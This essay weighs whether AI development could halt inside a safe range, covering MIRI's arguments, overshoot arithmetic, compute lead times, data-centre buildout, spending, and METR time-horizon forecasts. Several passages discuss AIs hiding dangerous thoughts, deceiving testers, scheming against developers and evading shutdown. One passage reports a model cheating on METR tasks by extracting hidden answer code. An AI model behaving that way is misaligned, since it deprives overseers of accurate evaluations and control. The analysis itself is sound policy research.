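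A better reason, from MIRI, is that the same abilities make an AI both useful and dangerous. To finish a long project, an AI has to foresee obstacles and keep working when its plans go wrong. If its goals were bad, the same skills would help it evade people who tried to stop it. Customers want AI that can do long projects, so companies can't easily leave those skills out.

This shows that usefulness and danger have a common source, but not that they appear at similar levels of ability. An AI could plan well enough to run a warehouse and still be hopeless at evading a government. The gap between the abilities these tasks require might be small or very large.

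That distance also determines how likely AI is to stop at a good level by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that a technical ceiling is equally likely to fall within any of the next six tenfold increases in effective compute, a millionfold increase in total. If the useful and safe range covers one of those tenfold increases, AI has about a one in six chance of stopping there. MIRI also doubts that a ceiling would last. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence* (2025), another page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how researchers overcame earlier obstacles in recognising images, playing Go and holding a conversation, and says that private investment in AI in 2025 was more than twenty times its 2012 level. This record makes a permanent stop less likely, though it can't show how long the next obstacle will take to overcome.

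MIRI thinks developers have no reliable way to spot warning signs early. Training an AI to avoid dangerous-looking thoughts may only teach it to hide them. The first AIs that try to deceive their testers do it badly, so observers may decide the behaviour is harmless.

AI progress can be hard to anticipate. Bostrom described an AI with two parts, one that uses specialised tricks and one that reasons generally. While the tricks still give better answers, observers can't measure any effect from improvements to the general part. Once the general part gives better answers than the tricks, the whole system starts improving quickly. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* has a timeline, based on the history of computer Go, in which AI is still less intelligent than a clever adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. People also underestimate progress on well-defined tests. According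 to Williams, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance in 2022 of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

McCluskey, by contrast, expects slowing AI to become politically easier as AI improves. He thinks at least half the difficulty comes from voters and politicians believing that the progress is mostly hype, which they will find harder to believe as capabilities grow. He is about 85% confident that, before any AI could conquer the world, there will be one that can convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons. An AI near human level might warn against building its successor, because the successor might not share its goals.

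Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different warnings. People will hardly miss AI's power when it is doing their jobs, but they could much more easily miss evidence that a particular AI would turn on its developers, since that AI would have a reason to hide it. So the claim that warnings come late is more plausible for an AI's goals than for its abilities.

### Three kinds of delay

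There is a physical delay in stopping because chips and buildings already ordered can keep arriving for a year or two after a government blocks new orders. But these lead times also mean that companies can't greatly speed up hardware growth during the months when governments are deciding what to do.

The research delay comes from experiments and training runs already under way. If a company is allowed to finish them before it stops, it ends up with a better model than it had on the day of the decision. Its researchers also keep what they learned from the experiments and can use it if they start again.

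The institutional delay is the time people need to notice a problem, agree on a response and enforce it. Testers have to recognise the problem and persuade their managers or a regulator. Several governments may then have to agree on terms, and inspectors have to find the chips. MIRI expects an unprepared response to be delayed by confusion, legal challenges and disputes over who is in charge, so it wants governments to build an "off switch" now. They would identify the developers, track the hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who can order a shutdown. This would shorten the institutional delay without requiring anyone to agree yet that AI has become too dangerous.

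These delays overlap, so adding them up is often a mistake. While governments negotiate for a year, chips arrive and training runs finish. If the rule they agree on covers all frontier training, the total delay is the time it took to bring the rule into force. If it only blocks new chip orders, chips already on order when the negotiations end will still be delivered, so the delivery time is added to the negotiating time.

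### The overshoot formula

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the overshoot is that factor raised to the power of the delay in years:

overshoot = (growth per year)^(delay in years)

As an illustration, take growth of 10 times a year, which is Genewein and colleagues' estimate, and suppose that nine months pass between somebody wanting a stop and the stop taking effect:

10^0.75 ≈ 5.6

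Developers would then have about 5.6 times as much effective compute when they stopped as when the alarm was raised. The nine-month delay is an assumption, chosen only to show the arithmetic. The multiple grows exponentially with the delay, so halving the delay to four and a half months cuts the multiple to about 2.4, while a two-year delay raises it to 100. If spending stayed flat and effective compute grew only 4.5-fold a year, the multiple after nine months would be about 3.1.

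The formula assumes that growth continues at the same pace until the halt and then stops immediately. But restrictions may slow growth in stages, or AI may speed up its own development during the delay.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily while effective compute has multiplied, so 5.6 times more effective compute does not mean 5.6 times more danger. Nine months adds only about 10 points to the index, a little less than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2. On the time horizon measure, nine months brings roughly two doublings, which would take AI from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take about a month. That is a big improvement, but AI companies already make improvements like it in a year.

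How dangerous those extra abilities are depends on what they are, who can use them and how good the defences are. A model that gets much better at geometry is hardly more of a threat, while a smaller gain in breaking into computers could be serious. Genewein and colleagues also stress that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent. But a small gain could also sharply increase the danger. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off*, also from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, raises the possibility that AI lacks only one "missing piece" and would advance quickly once a company found it. The page adds that its case against superintelligence does not depend on this.

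The overshoot therefore has to be compared with the width of the safe range. Suppose AI would go from very useful to dangerous only after a hundredfold increase in effective compute, which would take two years at a growth rate of 10 times a year. If the alarm came at the start of that range, a nine-month delay in stopping would still leave 15 months. If a threefold increase were enough, AI would become dangerous in under six months, before the delay was over.

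### Training runs can stop in a day

One objection is that very little of this momentum is binding. A company can halt a training run in a day. Chips that arrive afterwards add no capability unless somebody uses them, and a half-built data centre can't train anything. In the nine-month illustration, a ban on training would end the growth almost as soon as it took effect, however many chips were on order. The whole overshoot would come from the nine months it took to impose the ban.

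The best reply accepts this and emphasizes the institutional delay. Although an order to stop is easy to carry out, it is hard to obtain, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and a government can only command the companies within its reach. Even idle chips matter, because the more there are, the more a stop costs their owners and the faster anyone who breaks it or resumes later can make up the lost progress. How much these chips weaken a pause depends on how well it is enforced.

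This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. "Momentum" suggests that AI development can't stop quickly, whereas the remaining problem is mostly getting people to agree to stop. MIRI does not regard AI development as unstoppable either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that researchers will keep going unless humanity forbids it, and *The Problem* calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. But MIRI rejects waiting for clear danger first. It thinks nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies, so a "wait and see" policy is probably not survivable.

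### Nobody has measured the safe range

The claim that the useful and safe range is narrow is the most important premise for the conclusion, and it has the least evidence. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, made a similar objection to *The Problem*. He argued that AI about as good as people at programming, AI research and other remote work might exist for several years before anything wildly superhuman does. Developers could study those systems for signs of bad behaviour, use them for safety research, and perhaps rely on them to guard against stronger ones. He thinks three years of this would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely, but he still puts the overall risk at about 35%. Another critic in the discussion gives about 60% odds that AIs won't start scheming against their developers until somewhat after they outdo top experts at nearly everything. If so, the range could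 extend well beyond human level.

The width of the range also depends partly on what people do while AI is inside it, because better safeguards raise the level at which an AI becomes dangerous.

The strongest answer from MIRI's side in the discussion of *The Problem* is that a wide range would help less than it seems to. The situation is compared to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, at some point it can burn the city down, and everything its keepers learned while it was small has to work the first time. Shlegeris replied that lessons often carry over to new conditions. He argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that anyone who expects failure should say which differences will cause it. He accepts that the change is frightening if the AI is already working against its developers and waiting for its chance.

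The dragon is a fair argument for caution, but it concerns whether people could use a wide range well, not how wide the range is. A more direct reply is that nobody has shown the range to be wide either, and that people may only find its upper end by passing it. That is a strong reason not to rely on stopping late when a mistake might be permanent. But the possibility that the range is narrow only shows that AI progress may miss it, not that it probably will, as the original argument concluded. That conclusion requires an estimate of the range's width, which the people who make this argument have not given.

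## How much new computing capacity is already ordered or under construction

The hardware on its way is easier to measure than the safe range, which nobody has measured. Companies report what they have promised to buy, and researchers can use satellite images to track data centre construction. Lead times delay new hardware, but they also mean that hardware already ordered or under construction keeps arriving after enthusiasm or permission ends.

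### From rented chips to new factories

Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimated how long an AI company has to wait for more compute at different levels of investment. Epoch AI published their figures:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
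| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A small developer can rent hundreds of chips from a cloud provider at a few days' notice. Companies that need tens of thousands tend to buy them, and negotiation and delivery take tens of weeks. Housing hundreds of thousands of chips often requires a new building. Running a million or more requires over a gigawatt of electricity and perhaps a new power plant. In the United States, power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

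Beyond that, the chip factories become the limit. New manufacturing equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then has to install it and raise the share of chips that work. Second and Ho think that a $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced only one to two million H100s in 2024.

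Companies can sometimes beat these estimates by a wide margin. xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Second and Ho accept that political will and heavy upfront spending could shorten other projects too, and that developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Colossus is good evidence that data centres can be built quickly, but much weaker evidence that chip factories can, because companies still have to wait for ASML's machines.

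### A trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 or 2035

Second and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the lead time by roughly a year. Their projection starts from OpenAI's compute, which was probably worth over $15 billion in September 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

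Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so a delay of a year per step would by itself add only about two years. The forecast moves by five years because the delays accumulate. Second and Ho expect investors to pay for expansion in stages and to check the returns from each stage before funding the next, so a slow stage also postpones the decision to fund the next one. They doubt that anybody would pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

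The figure of one year per tenfold step is rough. Second and Ho later write that the increase might plausibly be four months "instead of 8 months", which implies a central estimate of eight months, not the year in their headline. Their table is consistent with either figure. Lead times grow by eight months per tenfold step between buying chips (half a year at about $170 million, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale) and upgrading a factory. They grow by a year per step between buying chips and building a very large data centre, and by about 15 months between buying chips and building a new factory. If the total delay shrinks in proportion, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2033 at eight months per step, and around 2032 at four.

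The leading AI companies have not yet slowed their spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute bill is almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year.

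These companies have partly avoided the longer lead times by taking a larger share of the chips that factories were already making. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, as xAI's first site is now called, and part of its successor. A deal like that has almost no lead time, although Second and Ho's table allows for renting only up to $30 million. But companies can't increase their share indefinitely. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would hold about 80% after five years and could then grow little faster than the factories. Second and Ho's slowdown therefore seems more likely around 2030 than in the next year or two.

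### If additions stopped growing

Installed compute would keep rising for years even if the industry stopped expanding its output of chips. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the capacity companies add has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions froze at today's rate and nobody retired old chips, the total would still grow by the same amount each year.

Call today's yearly rate of additions A. If additions have always grown 2.5-fold a year, A was 2.5 times smaller a year ago, 6.25 times smaller two years ago, and so on. Adding up everything installed in the past gives:

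installed compute = A ÷ ln 2.5 = A ÷ 0.916 ≈ 1.09 × A

Here ln 2.5, the natural logarithm of 2.5, is the growth rate in continuous terms. Turning the equation round, a year of additions at today's rate equals 0.916 of everything now installed. So, as a multiple of today's installed compute:

after one year: 1 + 0.916 ≈ 1.9

after two years: 1 + (2 × 0.916) ≈ 2.8

If additions instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the multiples would be 2.5 and 6.25. The freeze would therefore cut the two-year total by more than half. Growth under the freeze would also keep falling, to about 48% in the second year and 32% in the third.

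The simplifications make little difference over two years. Additions grew faster than 2.5-fold in 2023, but too few of today's chips date from before 2024 for this to change the total much. Retirements also matter little, because chips more than three years old would make up only about 6% of the stock. The growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI found some signs that it has slowed since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The estimate also predates the first recorded sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

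Freezing spending would slow growth less than freezing the amount of compute added each year, because the same money buys better chips each year. If chips at a given price improve by 30% to 50% a year, installed compute would slightly more than double in one year and reach 3.4 to 3.8 times its present level in two.

In both examples, companies are still buying chips. Under a ban on new orders, installed compute would grow only until existing orders were filled. If orders have grown 2.5-fold a year and take a year to fill, those deliveries would bring installed compute to 2.5 times its present level. If orders take six months to fill, the figure would be about 1.6 times. With a one-year backlog, a ban would allow more growth in the first year than a freeze, because the chips delivered that year would come from the larger orders companies placed before the ban.

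Some chips have left the factory but are not running yet. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in use by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Even if sales had stopped then, working capacity would still have grown by a quarter to two-thirds as the remaining chips were installed.

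### The sites under construction

Data centres show more directly what is coming, because a building needs foundations long before it has chips. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing hardware between them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the sites that will be the biggest when finished:

| Site | Planned power for computing | Expected completion |
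|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Together, these five would have 9.1 gigawatts, more than half of what all 99 sites have now. About 2.3 gigawatts of that is already running at Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. The researchers estimate power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, or from the number of chips when they know it, and expect their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. They include a planned site only if construction has started and it has a good chance of being finished.

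Computing capacity should grow faster than power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that a Google site called Goodnight would reach two million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and that Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Colossus 2, currently the largest by this measure, has about 1.5 million.

By late November 2026, four of the five largest sites had reached the capacity projected for them in June. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach one million H100-equivalents on 1 November and had 1.02 million. Meta's Prometheus was due to reach one million in October but had only 770,000. The projections have been fairly accurate so far, but Epoch AI made both them and the later estimates, so this is not an independent check.

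Over a longer period, expected dates have also moved earlier. In 2025, Second and Ho expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began. The current estimate is 2028, which would be about three years after work began.

Announced projects are much less certain than projects on the list. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes the sites in OpenAI's $500 billion building programme. In Michigan, satellite images showed work on the foundations of the first building. The site at Lordstown, Ohio, had some cleared land but no large data centre under construction, although OpenAI had said that Lordstown and a site in Texas could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027.

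### What companies have promised to spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion. In the third quarter, the four companies together spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. They have said spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks it will likely reach $1 trillion.

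Part of this money buys capacity that can't be used for some time. In the third quarter, Google put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres. Servers can be running within months, but the first chips installed in a new building may be ones Google hasn't bought yet.

Purchase commitments reach further ahead than annual budgets. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations. The $924 billion equals more than four years of spending at the 2026 rate, but it covers energy and inventory as well as computing capacity. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029.

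Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion to produce. At that rate, the $390 billion of supplies would last more than three years, or about 21 months if costs keep roughly doubling each year. These estimates assume that all of the money pays for parts, but some of it may pay for suppliers' factories instead.

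Adding these totals would count the same chips more than once. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers pay for chips that Microsoft or Meta will later buy. A rented data centre can also appear in one company's capital spending and another's leases. The figures are still fairly good evidence that the industry has planned for growth through 2027 and, in some cases, beyond 2028.

### Memory, chips and electricity

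Ordered capacity may not be delivered if a component is scarce. Memory is in very short supply, because a single rack of AI servers can need terabytes of fast, high-bandwidth memory. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects memory and processors, not electricity, to be the main limits by 2030, with memory the tighter limit, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unofficial summary of his views.

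Nvidia is paying suppliers to expand existing factories, which is faster than building new ones. It has agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer.

Patel thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts of electricity supply a year without much trouble, from gas plants, restarted nuclear plants and grid improvements. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists large power connections and permits among the scarce things that make a site valuable. Both may be right, because a country can have enough electricity overall while a particular site waits years for its connection.

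Local opposition causes similar delays. The American ballot measures of November 2026 made new sites harder to find, which probably affects projects due after 2028 more than buildings already half finished.

### How firm the plans are

Capital spending guidance is a plan that companies can change every quarter. Purchase commitments are firmer, but the totals don't show how much a company would have to pay to cancel them, and a supplier might agree to deliver later if a big customer was in trouble. The commitments protect growth much less against a change in the law than against a company changing its mind, because a ban on using new chips could leave both sides free to abandon an order.

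The adjustments so far look like delays rather than cancellations. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside providers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had more demand than it could supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Credit is probably a bigger risk. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, it did at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but not at Microsoft. The companies are still profitable, but more of the expansion now depends on outside funding. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to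 The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance even a young company. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for Google-designed chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees part of the repayment on $30 billion of the chip debt. The rest of the debt pays for data centres, and Google backs the rent.

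Epoch AI concludes from this that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a total bill approaching $7 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI has the better evidence for the next year or so, because the loans exist and the equipment has begun to arrive. But Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, because its revenue had passed $47 billion a year by May 2026 and its lenders relied heavily on guarantees from Google and Broadcom. If demand for AI fell, those two companies would lose business at the same time as the borrower.

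A default would also leave the chips intact. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the equipment sold. A credit crisis would therefore do more to prevent future orders than to remove capacity already delivered.

Investors have rewarded at least one company for financial restraint. In October, Oracle said it expected to spend less on buildings and equipment in financial 2029 and would limit additional financing to $20 billion before financial 2030. Its shares then rose by as much as 13%, according to the Chinese news report *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (Luo, 2026). Oracle had also promised plenty of cash by 2029, so the lower spending was only part of the appeal.

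Analysts have expected spending to keep growing after 2026, but more slowly. In July, FactSet (2026) gave estimates of more than $690 billion for the five companies' 2026 financial years and more than $900 billion by 2028, which is growth of about 14% a year. Forecasts like these have recently been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

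### Training or customers

New capacity adds to AI progress only if it is used for research, and much of it goes to other things. The five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's working total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks.

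The leading developers also have to decide how much of their own share goes to customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that they often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. If they buy too much, they lose money, and if they buy too little, customers leave. In April 2026, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing far faster than the capacity to produce it, so serving customers could take up much of the new hardware.

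But companies can move many of their chips between these uses. Second and Ho thought that even if total compute grew more slowly, developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share. A company that feared falling behind might do this and accept lower sales for a while. So the frozen-additions example doesn't limit research compute. If installed compute rose 1.9-fold in a year and a developer raised the share it used for research by half, its research compute would rise almost threefold.

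A ban on large training runs would shift chips from training to serving customers. While demand exceeds supply, the chips' owners could still earn money from them, so a ban would cost them less.

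## What happens to capabilities if computing growth slows

Once companies have built the computing capacity already on order, longer lead times and tighter credit may slow further growth. How much this would slow AI progress depends on how closely AI capabilities follow the computing power used to develop them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) predict that if research compute grows half as fast, METR's time horizon will also grow half as fast.

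### From computing growth to time horizons

Their model has two equations. One makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F is a function that Whitfill and colleagues do not specify at this stage. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C.

The other equation describes how fast the algorithms improve:

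yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

If the computation spent on experiments stayed fixed, algorithms would improve by a smaller percentage each year. If it grows steadily, algorithmic progress also settles at a steady rate, equal to λ/β times the growth rate of that computation. Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as old ones accumulate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that progress takes only months to settle at this rate when computing grows as fast as it has recently.

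If training and experiments also keep the same shares of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth in time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of bigger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of finding better algorithms.

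A forecast also requires an assumption about s, which might fall as models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues expect it to stay constant, based on past trends. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. If both rates were constant, s must have been constant too.

They estimate s at about 0.454 and cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by 1.95 gives about 0.89. Suppose that research compute quadruples every year:

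4^0.89 ≈ 3.4

The horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles about every seven months, which is the trend that Kwa and colleagues found. Now suppose that research compute only doubles every year, which is half the growth on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.89 ≈ 1.85

The doubling time becomes about 14 months. Slower growth would also reduce overshoot. If a stop took nine months to arrange, the horizon would grow about 1.6-fold in the meantime instead of 2.5-fold.

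Progress would slow more if companies stopped increasing the amount of computing capacity they add each year. At today's rate of additions, installed compute would reach about 3.7 times its present level in three years. If research compute grew by the same factor, the horizon would grow about 3.2-fold, from a working week to a little over three weeks, compared with about 35-fold on the old seven-month trend. So if the model is right, AI could come fairly close to a plateau while companies were still buying as many chips as they do now.

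### Seven years' delay under OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used the company's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep rising as it had since 2018. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028, then more slowly.

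Under these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that was one year away on the old trend now takes two years, a delay of one year. A milestone that was four years away takes eight, a delay of four years. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has further to go to reach the same length when growth slows.

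Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and OpenAI's plans are a weak basis for dates in the 2030s. The model is also based on research compute, so a developer could delay the effect on capabilities for a while by shifting chips from serving customers to research.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

If s is constant and the algorithms stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes in nearly the same way. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally would, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores.

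A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. But the trend levelled off at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same text as the smaller ones, so the extra computation helped less than it might have. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

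Whitfill and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families and shows some signs of diminishing returns. When they fitted a curve that allows for diminishing returns, the slowdown delayed the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

The test is also limited because neither family consists of reasoning models, which have produced the fastest gains since late 2024, and this matters more now than it did in 2025. The historical evidence is also less informative than the equations suggest. Computing, staff and investment all grew roughly exponentially over the same years, so almost any of them would track the time horizon. Computing did grow alongside the horizon, but the claim that slower growth in computing would have held it back comes mostly from the model's assumptions.

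### The assumption that software cannot carry progress alone

The most important of these assumptions is that researchers' labour does not limit algorithmic progress. In the main model, only experiments drive that progress, so a company that gained a million brilliant researchers but no extra chips would find better algorithms no faster than before. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts would fail once such a singularity began.

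They also sketch a version that includes human researchers' labour. It lets labour and experiments partly replace each other, and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. So including labour hardly changes the result, as long as the labour is human and grows at a human pace.

Much faster growth in research labour could make up for slower growth in computing. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to compensate if research compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling. No company could hire people that quickly, but AI systems might supply the extra labour. The calculation favours labour because it assumes that researchers' work can replace experiments without limit.

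METR provided the first evidence on this point in November 2026, when it estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a speed-up of this size from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about computing as a bottleneck. He thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, which he had always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so researchers could run out of improvements if training runs stopped growing.

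The main model treats labour as irrelevant, and the estimate from Anthropic is evidence against that. But Anthropic's computing was growing quickly throughout, so nobody has yet seen what AI researchers achieve when computing isn't growing quickly.

### Time horizons measured in 2026

The model was also built on a growth rate that no longer holds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision published in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave these doubling times:

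| Period | Older tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had not rerun the oldest models, so the revised figure for the whole period reuses some earlier measurements. But even on the older tasks, the horizon had grown faster since 2024 than before. So the constant growth that Whitfill and colleagues started from was already doubtful when they wrote.

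By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The latest figures from Kinniment and colleagues, a horizon of about a working week (40 hours) that doubles roughly every 3.6 months, are well ahead of the old trend of doubling every seven months. At the old rate, the best models would have gone from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 10 hours by November 2026. METR's revised tasks gave GPT-5 a longer horizon, 3 hours 34 minutes, but even from that starting point the old rate gives only about 16 hours.

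The 2033 date for one-month tasks now looks much too late. A working month is about 167 hours, which is roughly two doublings from the current horizon. AI would reach it in the middle of 2027 at the latest pace and in early 2028 at the old pace. Even if the doubling time rose to 14 months immediately, AI would get there in 2029. For the 80% version, assume for illustration that the horizon is a fifth as long, or about eight hours. AI would then reach a month in early 2028 at the latest pace and in late 2031 with a 14-month doubling time.

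None of this tests the claim about slowdowns, because computing has not slowed, but the new data do call into question the conversion from computing to capability. A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. With the exponent of 0.89, research compute would have to grow more than 13-fold a year to produce that, whereas frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold. Something else has contributed, and reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. Developers could increase it very quickly at first because it used so little of their computing, but it adds less growth once it takes up a large share.

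If the proportional rule still holds at the slower rate, halving the growth of computing would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven months. AI would then improve as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025, and few people at the time would have called that a plateau.

### How far to trust the measurements

Individual horizons are very uncertain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of these numbers as a robust measurement.

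People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, so METR estimated how long people would need for the other 26. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled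 people for the harder tasks, which might change the slope as well.

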